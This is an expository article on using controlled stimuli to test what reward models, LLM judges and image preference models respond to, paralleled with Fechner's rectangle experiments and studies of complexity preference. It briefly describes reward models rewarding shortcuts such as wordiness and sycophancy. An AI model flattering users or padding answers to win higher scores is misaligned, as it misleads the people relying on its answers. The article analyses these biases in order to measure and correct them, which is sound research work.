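# Controlled Stimulus Design for Testing What Preference Models Detect

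## What a preference model is, and why its score is hard to interpret

A preference model scores or ranks outputs, such as written answers or generated pictures, as a stand-in for human preference. AI developers use these models because human judgement is slow and expensive, while a model can score millions of outputs. A high score predicts that people would like the output, but it does not identify which property produced the score. An answer may score well because it is correct, because it is long, or because it agrees with whoever asked the question.

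Controlled stimulus design can distinguish these possibilities. A stimulus is any item, such as a pattern, a painting or a paragraph, that an experimenter shows to a person or a model to elicit a judgement. The experimenter builds or selects stimuli that differ in only one property, then checks whether the judgement changes. Psychologists of art have used this method with human viewers since 1876, and AI researchers now use it with preference models.

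### Reward models, LLM judges and image models

The two main kinds of preference model for text are reward models and LLM judges. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "preference model" for both.

A reward model learns from human comparisons to give an output a numerical score. People see a prompt (a question or an instruction) with two answers and pick the one they prefer. The developer takes an existing language model, attaches a small component that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, and trains the combined model until the chosen answers tend to score higher than the rejected ones. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that scored well. Reward models also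 select outputs in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N answers to the same prompt and the user gets the one with the top score, as Lambert (2025) describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) mentions a third use, picking out good examples for another model to imitate.

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted in ordinary language to rate an output or choose between two. It needs no special training. Lambert reproduces the prompt from MT-Bench, an early test of chatbots. The prompt instructs the judge to be impartial, to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to explain its comparison briefly, and to end with a verdict for one assistant, the other, or a tie. It also tells the judge not to let the length of the answers influence the verdict.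 Whether that instruction works needs to be tested, because the judge's written explanation may not describe what determined its choice. Several chatbot leaderboards, including AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, use such verdicts, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes that LLM judges are also used to improve models during training and to build datasets.

Image preference models take a prompt and a picture and return a score, though some, like the LAION aesthetic predictor, ignore the prompt and rate only visual quality. PickScore and ImageReward are well-known examples that learned from human comparisons. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent model trained on about five million votes from Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare two pictures without knowing which generator made which.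 The votes covered more than 100 generators. The researchers then used the model's scores as one of the signals for training image generators.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a score *r* and makes the probability that a person prefers output A to output B depend only on the difference between their scores:

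$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model predicts that about 82% of people would pick A. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

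Leaderboards often use the same arithmetic on another scale. Under the usual Elo convention, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. On Arena's image leaderboard of 4 September 2026, nano-banana-2 scored 1261 and Hunyuan-image-3.0 scored 1151. That 110-point lead implies that nano-banana-2 wins about 65% of their head-to-head comparisons.

Training fits the model's scores to human choices. For each choice, the training procedure computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. In the example above, the penalty is about 0.2 if the person picked A and about 1.7 if the person picked B. The procedure adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty. The penalty does not depend on why the person picked A.

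The resulting scores have no natural zero. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same probability as 2.0 and 0.5. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 3 for a poem and 1 for a recipe therefore does not show that the poem is better, because people compared poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats a reward model as a proxy and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute amount of value.

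The formula also assumes that an output's score doesn't depend on what it is compared with. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) states this assumption for image models, where it lets developers train on pairs and then score one picture at a time. A single number therefore has to represent everything people care about. Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, by two different chatbots, and asks which is better. One reader might judge by the rhymes and another by the imagery, but a reward model has to place both poems on one scale. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) similarly criticizes image reward models for compressing many-sided preferences into one score, which makes the score hard to interpret.

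### Why agreement with people is not enough

Developers usually test a preference model by keeping some human comparisons out of the training data and counting how often the model gives the higher score to the output that people chose. A small invented dataset shows why this agreement rate cannot establish what the model responds to.

Suppose people compare 100 pairs of answers and always pick the better one. Better answers tend to cover more, so the better answer is longer in 80 pairs and shorter in the other 20. A model that only counts words always picks the longer answer, so it agrees with people on 80 pairs. A second model ignores length and detects quality, but it gets one pair in five wrong regardless of which answer is longer, so it also agrees on 80. A third model gives equal weight to word count and the second model's judgment of quality, picks at random when they conflict, and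 on average agrees with people on 80 pairs as well.

| Model | Agrees, of the 80 pairs where the better answer is longer | Agrees, of the 20 pairs where the better answer is shorter | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts words | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| Detects quality, with errors | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| Weighs both equally | 72 | 8 | 80% |

Training favours a model that weighs both length and quality. A model that gives the two responses in every pair equal odds has an average Bradley–Terry loss of 0.69. Using only word count lowers the loss to 0.50, as does using only the imperfect quality detector. Adding the two together lowers it to 0.37, because a pair on which both cues agree justifies more confidence than either cue alone. Training that works exactly as intended will therefore give weight to length, even though the people who supplied these choices did not care about it.

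An equivalent of the word counter's 80% can be calculated for real datasets. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "length heuristic agreement" for the accuracy of always choosing the longer answer.

Splitting the pairs by length, as the table does, exposes the word counter. But this only works for properties someone has thought to measure, and the 20 unusual pairs may differ in other ways too. They may all be simple factual questions that need only a one-line answer, for example. If the longer answer were better in all 100 pairs, there would be no unusual pairs to separate. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar case, in which every picture has either a star in the top right or bottom left corner or a moon in one of the other two. A network can sort these pictures by shape, number of white pixels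 or position. More pictures of the same kind can't distinguish these three rules, but pictures with the stars and moons in new positions can. The paper adds that enlarging a dataset does not by itself remove such ambiguities.

The toy dataset also unrealistically had people always pick the better answer. If tired raters skim two answers and pick the longer one, a model that copies them will agree with them very well but track quality badly. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows formally that no analysis of passively collected comparisons alone can separate what raters value from what they pay attention to and from their default habits of choice.

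### Building the comparison

Researchers can avoid this problem by constructing pairs instead of using the ones they find. Most of the vocabulary for doing this comes from experimental psychology.

A *confound* is a property that varies together with the one under test and could explain the result instead. In the toy dataset, length is a confound for quality. *Matching* means choosing or building stimuli that are equal on named confounds, for example by pairing every good answer with a bad one of the same word count. Matching controls only for the confounds the experimenter names, so two 150-word answers can still differ in tone, layout and vocabulary.

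*Factorial crossing* means testing every combination of two properties, which lets the experimenter measure the effect of each separately. To study correctness and length, an experimenter would write four answers to a question: short and correct, long and correct, short and wrong, long and wrong. Suppose a reward model scores them 1.0, 1.8, 0.2 and 1.0. Correctness and length then add 0.8 points each, and the model gives a short correct answer the same score as a long wrong one.

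A *counterfactual pair* is two versions of one item that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single attribute. Bharadwaj and colleagues give the example of a plain sentence on the benefits of exercise (a healthier heart, stronger bones, a better mood) beside the same three benefits as a numbered list. They prefer such pairs to correlations because a correlation can mix the effects of several features. Even in a pair, though, other attributes may change. Lengthening a text, for example, means adding words, and added words usually carry some meaning. A careful experimenter therefore includes a *manipulation check*, a separate measurement of whether the edit changed only the intended property, for instance by asking readers whether the longer version contains any new facts.

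A *shortcut* is a feature that correlated with quality in the training data and that a model rewards even when quality is absent. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, name wordiness, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as shortcuts for reward models. For example, a model that scores a wrong solution to a sum higher after someone pads it is using wordiness as a shortcut. *Quality sensitivity*, by contrast, is a judge's tendency to prefer the better item when surface features are equal or favor the worse one, such as by ranking a correct two-line proof above a flawed two-page proof.

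To call one proof better than another, the experimenter needs a *quality criterion*, an outside standard such as correctness, expert rating or authorship. In arithmetic, an answer key is enough. The choice is harder elsewhere, and *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses it for legal writing. One option is an external indicator, such as which of two briefs the winning side filed. But outcomes also depend on the facts, the law and the judge's leanings, so an evaluator who guessed the winners correctly might be responding to those. Another option is to create the difference deliberately, for example by instructing a language model to write at several levels of quality. This avoids circularity, but the result then depends on whether the instructions produced the intended difference. Yang and colleagues observe that agreement among raters is no substitute for either option,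 because raters can converge on surface cues that have little to do with quality.

### Three questions about one feature

Disputes about biased preference models often confuse three questions: whether the model responds to a feature, whether it should, and whether it responds to quality when that feature is held fixed.

Whether a judge responds to length is a causal question. A good counterfactual pair can answer it without any criterion for quality, because the experimenter only needs to know that one version is longer and that it scored higher.

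Whether a preference model *should* respond to length depends on what the extra length contains and what the scores are for. Singhal and colleagues allow that rewarding length may be legitimate, because longer answers can be more informative, and *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) attributes the success of longer answers to the greater amount of information in them. Padding adds length without information, so this reason does not apply to it. Bharadwaj and colleagues settle such cases by asking people to judge the same pairs. In their view, a good model favours the altered version about as often as people do, which need not be half the time. This gives a definite standard, but one that suits a developer who wants to predict what customers will choose better than one who wants correct medical answers, since people may share the model's weakness.

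Testing whether the judge responds to quality at equal length requires a quality criterion and either matching or crossing, and the result can't be inferred from the answers to the other two questions. The reward model with the four scores above added 0.8 points for length and still ranked correct answers over wrong ones at each length. Another model's scores might depend on neither length nor correctness, so removing a shortcut from a model does not by itself make it sensitive to quality.

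Empirical aesthetics, the branch of psychology that measures what people find beautiful or pleasing, has studied these questions in human viewers since Gustav Theodor Fechner founded the field in nineteenth-century Germany. Its researchers start with a problem similar to interpreting a reward score. A museum visitor prefers one painting to another, and the two differ in colour, subject, size, amount of detail, fame and much else. To find out which difference mattered, researchers alter or select pictures and collect pairwise choices, rankings, ratings and reaction times. Preference modelling has inherited part of this tradition. Yang and colleagues trace the case for pairwise comparison to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who held in 1927 that people can tell two stimuli apart more reliably than they can put a value on one. Testing human viewers has its own difficulties, because they get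 tired and bored and remember what they saw a minute ago. A finished reward model gives the same picture the same score every time, but its training data may already have included a famous painting used in the test.

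## Fechner's rectangles: varying a single proportion

In 1854 the German writer Adolf Zeising proposed that a single proportion, the golden section, runs through nature and art and explains much of their beauty. Two lengths are in this proportion when the ratio of the longer to the shorter equals the ratio of their sum to the longer, which is about 1.618. Zeising looked for this ratio in the human body and in admired buildings. Fechner (1876), in *Vorschule der Aesthetik*, thought such evidence weak. A body or a façade has so many lengths that a measurer has some freedom to choose which to compare, and people like it for many reasons unrelated to its proportions. Fechner wanted the simplest possible test, so he used plain rectangles.

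### Ten white cards

Fechner cut ten rectangles out of white card, ranging from a square to one two and a half times as long as it was wide. One had sides in the ratio 34 to 21, very close to the golden section. He spread them on a black board, in a new random order and at varied angles for each person, and asked which looked most pleasing, leaving aside any use it might have. He often also asked which looked least pleasing. Over several years, 228 men and 119 women took part. They were aged about 16 and over and had many different occupations, but all came from the educated classes. Anyone who couldn't decide between two cards gave half a vote to each.

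| Ratio of sides | Men choosing it as most pleasing | Women choosing it as most pleasing | Votes for least pleasing (of 245) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 (square) | 2.7% | 3.4% | 68.2 |
| 6:5 (1.20) | 0.2% | 0.3% | 48.3 |
| 5:4 (1.25) | 3.1% | 0% | 23.0 |
| 4:3 (1.33) | 2.0% | 3.4% | 6.0 |
| 29:20 (1.45) | 5.9% | 11.4% | 3.0 |
| 3:2 (1.50) | 22.3% | 17.2% | 1.0 |
| 34:21 (1.62) | 34.5% | 35.8% | 0 |
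| 23:13 (1.77) | 21.6% | 17.0% | 2.0 |
| 2:1 (2.00) | 6.3% | 9.9% | 6.1 |
| 5:2 (2.50) | 1.4% | 1.7% | 87.5 |

Later writers usually quote 347 people and about 35% for the golden rectangle, and both figures match this table. Nobody called that rectangle the least pleasing. But almost two thirds of the votes went to other cards, most of them to its two neighbours.

All ten cards had the same area as a square with 80 mm sides. If Fechner had kept the short side at 80 mm, the longest card would have had two and a half times the area of the square, and a liking for big cards would have looked like a liking for long ones. Matching the cards on area left other measurements unmatched, such as perimeter, which was 354 mm for the longest card and 320 mm for the square. Changing a rectangle's proportions always changes at least one other measurement, so the experimenter has to decide which to hold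 constant.

The peak at the golden section is also less sharp than it looks, because the ratios were unevenly spaced. Someone whose ideal was 1.67 had to settle for the 1.62 card. That card could receive votes from everyone with an ideal between about 1.56 and 1.69, while the 3:2 card covered a narrower band because it had a close neighbour at 1.45. Dividing each card's share by the width of its band, on a logarithmic scale, gives the golden rectangle 4.2% of the votes for every 1% change in ratio, compared with 3.7% for the 3:2 rectangle and 1.9% for the 23:13 rectangle. Fechner himself warned readers about the spacing. A similar correction in *Golden rectangles (Fechner)* (2017), an unsigned blog post, leaves the golden section only slightly ahead of 3:2.

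Most people wavered over the choice, some changed their minds during the test, and those who repeated it later often picked a neighbouring ratio. Some who chose the square said it must be the most beautiful because it was the most regular, so Fechner discounted their choices as based on theory. He said less about his own influence, though he questioned people in person, knew what Zeising had predicted, and remarked that the golden rectangle appealed especially to people whose taste he already trusted.

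Fechner concluded that Zeising had overrated the golden rectangle. It and the rectangles closest to it had an advantage, but a much weaker one than symmetry had. Cain (2026), in *The rise of golden numberism*, says the experiment is widely misreported, since Fechner concluded only that people favoured a range of rectangles.

### Choice, production and use

Fechner called this procedure the method of choice and proposed two others to check it. In the method of production, people make the shape they like best. In the method of use, the researcher measures objects already in use. Each method has a different weakness. The method of choice limits people to the options offered, the method of production depends on how well they draw, and the objects measured in the method of use reflect practical needs as well as taste.

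Fechner measured many everyday objects. The proportions of the printed area in 40 novels from a lending library averaged almost exactly the golden section, and bricks, chocolate bars and writing paper came close. Visiting cards were longer because they had to fit a name. Gallery paintings were considerably squarer, which surprised him. He could explain most of the exceptions by their purpose, but an investigator who is that free to explain exceptions can defend almost any hypothesis.

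Experiments in which people produce the proportion themselves have given mixed results. *Experimental approach to the study of beauty* (Vico-Prieto, Cagigas and colleagues, 2016) describes a 1903 experiment in which Angier asked nine people to divide a line at the most pleasing place, 72 times each. Only two regularly chose the golden section. A review of the experiments, *The Psychological Approach to the "Golden Section"* (Ohta and Nakajima, 1989), reports a result more favorable to the golden section, from Svensson in 1977. In that study, 48 students each divided ten lines, and the longer part averaged 1.58 times the shorter. Fechner himself had found that people clearly preferred a horizontal line cut in half to one cut at the golden section.

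Fechner also tried the method of choice on real art. Two versions of Hans Holbein's *Madonna of Burgomaster Meyer*, one from Dresden and one from Darmstadt, hung in the same exhibition in Dresden in 1871, and Fechner provided an album where visitors could write down how they compared. Few gave a usable answer, and even a larger sample would have been unreliable because experts were arguing over which picture was the original. Fechner had observed the year before, in *Der Streit um die beiden Madonnen von Holbein*, that the questions of authenticity and beauty had almost merged. From 5 September, newspapers printed a declaration by leading art historians that the Darmstadt picture was the original and the Dresden one a free copy (Bader, 2010). Visitors who preferred the Darmstadt Madonna might have done so because they had read this declaration. The two paintings also differed in many ways.

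### How the range of options creates a favourite

In 1974 the psychologist Michael Godkewitsch noticed that experimenters had usually put the golden rectangle near the middle of the series they offered, so people may have been choosing it for its position. To separate the effects of proportion and position, he made 15 black rectangles with ratios from 1.00 to 2.64 and divided them into three overlapping sets of nine. The golden rectangle was the second longest in one set, the middle one in another and the second shortest in the third. Each of 165 people saw a single set and ranked all nine rectangles by repeatedly picking a favourite and putting it aside.

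Ohta and Nakajima report that rectangles near the middle of whichever set people saw got the best average ranks. The golden rectangle did well on average when it was in the middle. But people most often picked the shapes at the ends as their first choice.

An invented example shows how both can happen. Ten people each rank three rectangles. Four prefer squatter rectangles, four prefer longer ones, and two have no fixed taste and avoid extremes. Those two people rank the middle rectangle first and tie the other two rectangles for second, so each tied rectangle gets a rank of 2.5.

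| Ratios offered | First choices | Average rank (1 is best) | Apparent favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | 4, 2, 4 | 2.1, 1.8, 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 | 4, 2, 4 | 2.1, 1.8, 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 1.6, 1.8, 2.0 | 4, 2, 4 | 2.1, 1.8, 2.1 | 1.8 |

The rankings of the eight people with firm tastes cancel out, so the two who avoid extremes decide the average. The middle card therefore has the best average rank, even though it has the fewest first choices. If the experimenter shifts the range, the apparent favourite shifts too, although nobody's taste has changed.

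Fechner had suspected something like this, and wrote that he deliberately kept the golden rectangle away from the middle of his series. It was off-center by count, with six squarer cards and three longer ones, but still near the middle by ratio. On the logarithmic scale he recommended, the midpoint between 1 and 2.5 is 1.58, close to the golden section's 1.62.

Even so, Godkewitsch's artefact doesn't fully account for Fechner's table. Fechner counted first choices, and his peaked in the middle, whereas Godkewitsch's clustered at the ends. Something else must have differed, perhaps the people, the cards or the questioner. *Golden rectangles (Fechner)* reports that a careful 1997 repetition of the original experiment did not confirm its result.

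Defenders of the golden section noticed that Godkewitsch's rectangles varied in area as well as proportion. He had kept the short side at 5 cm, so his longest rectangle had 2.64 times the area of his square. In 1976 John Benjafield tested 180 people with the same ratios in two versions, one with Godkewitsch's growing areas and one with equal areas. With growing areas, people tended to prefer the bigger rectangles. With equal areas, preference rose near the golden section in the two sets where it was off-centre but not in the third. Piehl, who had earlier replicated Godkewitsch's result, then showed 120 people every possible pair of equal-area rectangles, and the golden one ranked first.

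That objection is fair and shows why Fechner was right to equalize area. But Ohta and Nakajima point out that Benjafield had also changed the procedure and the scoring method, so size may not explain the whole difference. In 1980 Plug gave 523 students equal-area diamond shapes in three overlapping ranges and got Godkewitsch's pattern again, with first choices at the ends and the best average ranks near the middle. The same students then drew the ellipse they found most pleasing. Their ellipses were between 1.60 and 1.79 times as long as they were wide, and the diamonds they had seen beforehand made no detectable difference. Plug thought interest in the golden section hypothesis would fade on its own, while Ohta and Nakajima took his ellipses as evidence for it. A ratio somewhere around 1.5 to 1.8 seems to have some general appeal, at least among the mostly Western people tested, but the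 case for 1.618 in particular is poor.

Even in a choice between two options, the result can depend on what a proportion is compared with. Vico-Prieto and colleagues altered black-and-white versions of Mondrian paintings so that the main dividing line fell at the golden section, halfway across, or a sixth of the way across. Students had a second and a half to choose between two versions. They preferred the golden section to the one-sixth division but not to the halfway division. An experimenter who had tested only the first pair might have concluded that the students favored the golden section itself.

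An LLM judge that ranks several answers together could show the same artefact. If a 200-word answer does best among answers of 100 to 300 words, the tester can check whether it still does best among answers of 200 to 400 words. A reward model that scores each answer separately is not affected by the other answers, but if its scores rise steadily up to 300 words, the longest length tested, the tester cannot tell where they would start to fall.

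### An average that describes nobody

Fechner did not select people for good taste because he reasoned that bad taste departs from good taste equally often in either direction, so averaging people's choices should cancel the errors and give the proportion that good taste prefers. This works if people share one ideal and miss it at random, but if their ideals differ, the average may be a proportion that hardly anyone likes best. Suppose half of a group likes squares and the other half likes rectangles with a ratio of 2.24. Their average favourite is 1.62, the golden section, which none of them chose. *The golden ratio as an ecological affordance leading to aesthetic attractiveness* (2021) offers this as one reason studies disagree, since the golden ratio can be the mean without being the most frequent choice. Its own experiments found a slight preference for the ratio in photographs of people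 and none in geometric figures.

Early studies found that people's tastes in rectangles varied. When Lalo repeated Fechner's choice experiment in 1908, the golden rectangle and those closest to it in shape were again popular, but 27% of people preferred one of the two most extreme shapes. In 1917 the psychologist Edward Thorndike had college students, nearly all of them women, rank twelve rectangles. He called the diversity of tastes behind the average preference for the golden section "really very great".

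People's choices might vary only because they answer carelessly when they don't care. McManus tested this in 1980 with paired comparisons, in which people with real preferences should mostly choose consistently instead of contradicting themselves as they would if choosing at random. He found weak preferences in the group as a whole but strong and stable ones in individuals. McManus, Cook and Hunt (2010) repeated the study with 79 people at computers and got the same result, and the response times also fitted coherent preferences. A form of factor analysis that groups people by the similarity of their choices then produced two main factors, which the researchers labelled "square" and "rectangle". People combined these factors in different ways, and some preferred shapes that others avoided.

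The researchers found no correlation between a person's rectangle preferences and the Big Five personality traits, tolerance of ambiguity, artistic activities or any of their other measures. Art training may have some influence. *The Effect of Verbal Instruction and Artistic Background on the Aesthetic Judgment of Rectangles* reports that the average ratings of untrained viewers asked for their personal preference peaked near the golden section, while those of art-school viewers peaked at the square. People also disagree in other aesthetic judgments. According to *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* (2024), studies commonly find that individual taste explains at least half the variance in aesthetic judgments.

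Training a reward model on pooled data can hide such divisions. If half the raters always prefer squares to long rectangles and half always prefer the reverse, the Bradley–Terry formula gives both shapes the same score, as it would if every rater had chosen at random. Averaging can also hide how a trained model behaves. Suppose a model adds a point for numbered lists on 50 how-to questions and subtracts one on 50 letters of condolence. The average effect of lists is zero, although lists change every score. A tester can catch this by plotting the effect for each prompt before averaging. The same check would have helped psychologists studying complexity, whose averaged curves hid two groups of viewers with opposite tastes.

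## Complexity: from random polygons to generated patterns

Complexity, the amount and variety of elements in a stimulus, cannot be described by a single number the way a rectangle's proportions can. Psychologists who wanted to know whether people like simple or complex things therefore first had to decide what to count. A picture can be complex because it contains many shapes, because the shapes differ from one another, or because their arrangement follows no plan. The same difficulty arises in testing preference models, since a longer answer or a busier image usually differs from the alternative in several of these ways at once.

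### Birkhoff's formula

In 1933 the American mathematician George David Birkhoff proposed that aesthetic value is order divided by complexity:

$$M = \frac{O}{C}$$

For a polygon, C is the number of separate straight lines on which its sides lie. O adds points for symmetry, balance and alignment with the horizontal and vertical, and subtracts points for awkward features. A square has a C of 4. It gets one point for mirror symmetry, one for balance, two for rotational symmetry and two for alignment, so M is 6/4, or 1.5, the highest value among the 90 polygons Birkhoff rated. An ordinary rectangle gets one point less for rotational symmetry, so its M is 1.25, whatever its proportions. Fechner's earlier results conflict with this, since his viewers rarely chose the square and clearly favoured some rectangles over others.

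The psychologist Hans Eysenck compared the values from Birkhoff's formula, which divides order by complexity, with people's judgements of polygons. According to *Comparison of Outlier-Tolerant Models for Measuring Visual Complexity*, the results suggested that complexity adds to beauty, as order does, rather than reducing it. Eysenck proposed multiplying the two instead. An experimenter can tell the formulas apart only with shapes that differ in complexity, because at equal complexity both favour the shape with more order. For example, if one shape has an order of 4 and a complexity of 4, and another has an order of 9 and a complexity of 10, division puts the first ahead, by 1.0 to 0.9, while multiplication puts the second ahead, by 90 to 16.

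### Shapes made by chance

Birkhoff's polygons included stars and crosses, which people may like or dislike for what they stand for. In 1956 the psychologists Fred Attneave and Malcolm Arnoult published methods for making random shapes. In one method, the experimenter plots random points, for example ten, and joins the outermost ones into a polygon without dents. For each leftover point, the experimenter then replaces a randomly chosen side with two sides that meet at that point, as long as no lines cross. The result is a ten-sided shape that nobody designed. More points give more sides, and the experimenter can make many shapes with the same number of sides, so that a finding does not depend on one shape that happens to be attractive or ugly.

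In 1957, Attneave tested what makes such shapes look complex. The number of turns in the outline, symmetry, and the variation in the angles together explained about 90% of the variance in people's complexity ratings. Whether symmetry made a shape look simpler depended on which turns were counted when matching it to an irregular shape. Suppose a symmetrical shape has twelve turns, six of which mirror the other six. People tended to judge such a shape simpler than an irregular one with twelve turns, but more complex than an irregular one with six.

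People may still see things in a shape generated at random. In *Aesthetic Perception of Line Patterns*, Stanischewski, Altmann and colleagues (2020) showed 83 students abstract computer-generated line patterns. Afterwards, 27 reported that things they seemed to see in the patterns had influenced their ratings.

### Berlyne and the inverted U

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne built a theory of aesthetic preference on experiments with abstract stimuli. He called complexity, novelty and uncertainty "collative" properties because a viewer notices them by comparing elements with one another, or the whole pattern with what the viewer has seen before or expects. Abstract patterns suit the study of all three because the experimenter can set the number of elements, knows that nobody has seen the pattern before, and can calculate how unpredictable it is.

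*The Order & Complexity Toolbox for Aesthetics (OCTA)* (Van Geert, Bossens and Wagemans, 2022) describes patterns of black and white squares that Smets designed and Berlyne used in some of his studies. If each of 36 squares can be black or white independently, the pattern holds 36 bits of information. If the right half mirrors the left, only 18 squares can vary independently, so the pattern holds 18 bits. Smets also measured how predictable people found a pattern by asking them to reproduce it and calculating the percentage of squares they got right.

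Berlyne found that whether people prefer complex stimuli depends on how preference is measured. In 1963 he reported that people looked longer at complex stimuli than at simple ones and rated the complex ones more interesting but less pleasing. After seeing two stimuli for several seconds, people tended to choose the simpler one to look at again.

His explanation of preference, set out in *Aesthetics and Psychobiology* (1971), rests on arousal, meaning how alert and stirred up a person is. Every stimulus has some power to arouse. Its collative properties contribute most, but brightness, loudness and meaning also add to the total. A moderate amount of arousal activates a reward system in the brain. A larger amount also activates an aversion system, which needs more to set it off but ends up stronger. Liking is the difference between the two. With invented numbers, and with the S-shaped function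 σ from the Bradley–Terry formula, the theory might look like this for a stimulus with arousing power *a*:

$$\text{liking} = \sigma(2(a-2)) - 1.5\,\sigma(2(a-4))$$

Liking is then 0.1 when *a* is 1, rises to 0.7 when *a* is 3, and falls to −0.3 when *a* is 5. This is the inverted U, in which people like medium complexity best. The theory also predicts that if vivid colours add one unit of arousal, the best amount of complexity falls from about three units to about two.

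Experiments have given conflicting results. *Examining Complexity across Domains* (Marin and Leder, 2013) lists many studies of pictures and music that found an inverted U and many others that found a straight line or no clear relation.

Martindale, Moore and Borkum (1990), in *Aesthetic Preference*, tested three of the theory's predictions in seven experiments. The predictions were that liking follows an inverted U, that the sources of arousal add up and so trade off against one another, and that collative properties such as complexity matter most. The results went against the theory. Liking rose or fell steadily more often than it followed an inverted U, and what a stimulus meant and how typical it was of its kind predicted liking better than its complexity did.

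The third prediction is the hardest to test with random polygons. They have hardly any meaning and belong to no familiar category, so little besides complexity can influence how much people like them. If the number of sides explains most of the differences in liking, that shows only what matters among random polygons. Measuring the importance of complexity relative to meaning requires stimuli that vary in both, and the result still depends on how widely each varies.

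### One average, two groups

The inverted U may also be an average that describes hardly anyone, a weakness Fechner's critics had already found in preferences for rectangles. Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016), in *Liking versus Complexity*, generated 144 grey patterns with an algorithm that fills a square with shapes of one kind (circles, hexagons, squares or triangles). The algorithm places the shapes at random without overlap, each smaller than the last, until they cover 55% of the area or number 5,000. One setting controls the size of the first shape and how fast the later ones shrink, and they used 36 values of it for each kind of shape. Thirty people saw every pattern for one second and rated how much they liked it from 1 to 9. They then saw the patterns again and rated their complexity, in that order so that familiarity from the complexity task could not affect liking.

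Averaged over everyone, liking followed an inverted U as complexity rose. A clustering algorithm, which groups people with similar ratings, found that two groups fitted best. Liking fell with complexity in the group of 20 (a correlation of −0.79) and rose with it in the group of 10 (0.87). Both groups gave the patterns similar complexity ratings, so they seem to have perceived complexity similarly but differed in how much they liked it. A statistical model with a separate straight line for each group fitted the liking ratings much better than one with a single curve for everyone.

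Two features of the analysis weaken it. The algorithm formed the groups from the same liking ratings that the two-line model then had to fit, which gave that model an advantage. A fairer test would sort people by their ratings of half the patterns and examine their ratings of the other half. The other problem is arithmetical, because the average of two straight lines is another straight line. In the fitted model, liking falls by 0.285 per unit of complexity in the larger group and rises by 0.434 in the smaller one. Weighted by group size, that averages to a fall of 0.045, which is almost flat and has no peak. The peak can only come from bends in the groups' own curves, as these invented ratings show:

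| | Simple | Medium | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines: 20 people who like simple patterns | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Straight lines: 10 people who like complex patterns | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| **Average of all 30** | **5.3** | **5.0** | **4.7** |
| Bent lines: 20 people who like simple patterns | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Bent lines: 10 people who like complex patterns | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| **Average of all 30** | **5.0** | **6.0** | **3.7** |

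In the bent version, neither group likes medium patterns best, but these patterns have the highest average because both groups like them nearly as much as their favourites. Güçlütürk and colleagues' central point therefore still holds, although their two straight lines alone do not produce the curve the researchers set out to explain.

The same approach gave a similar split in music. In *Decomposing Complexity Preferences for Music*, Güçlütürk and van Lier (2019) reanalysed the ratings that 353 people had given online to 25 short song excerpts, using complexity scores from 40 earlier judges. One group of 190 preferred the more complex songs, and another of 163 preferred the simpler ones. This time the averaged ratings showed no significant bend, so there was no inverted U to explain. The excerpts ranged from country to avant-garde classical music, so the group that seems to like complexity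 may simply like classical music and jazz. Güçlütürk and van Lier also mention a study by Spehar and colleagues that found four groups among viewers of fractal-like images, including one that preferred the middle of the range. Some people may therefore fit Berlyne's curve, although the average cannot show how many.

Tests of image preference models have also produced inverted-U curves, and averaging one model's scores over many pictures could create a misleading peak in the same way.

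### What else changes when elements are added

Suppose an experimenter adds more elements to a pattern. If the elements do not overlap, three other quantities are tied to their number:

$$\text{share of area covered} = \frac{\text{number of elements} \times \text{average size of an element}}{\text{area of the display}}$$

Doubling the number of elements in a pattern also changes something else, such as their size or the area they cover. Palumbo, Ogden and colleagues (2015), in *Does Preference for Abstract Patterns Relate to Information Processing and Perceived Duration?*, showed 42 people symmetrical checkerboards with between 25 and 900 squares. They kept the size of the board and the balance of black and white constant, so the squares shrank from 64 pixels across to about 11. Complexity had no overall effect on how attractive people found the boards. This average could mean that number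 does not matter, that a liking for more squares cancelled a dislike of smaller ones, or that two groups of viewers had opposite preferences that cancelled out.

Geometry links other properties. Stanischewski and colleagues wanted to separate the appeal of curved lines from that of edge-orientation entropy, which is high when the direction of one edge is a poor predictor of the direction of the others. They crossed curved or angular lines with high or low entropy and with 5, 10, 20 or 40 lines, and made ten images for each of the 16 combinations. Because a curved line contains many directions and a straight line only one, curvature itself adds some entropy. The researchers sorted the images by hand to reduce this difference and corrected for the rest statistically. The entropy labels are also relative to the number of lines. The "low" entropy patterns with ten lines measured about 3.97, slightly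 above the "high" entropy patterns with five.

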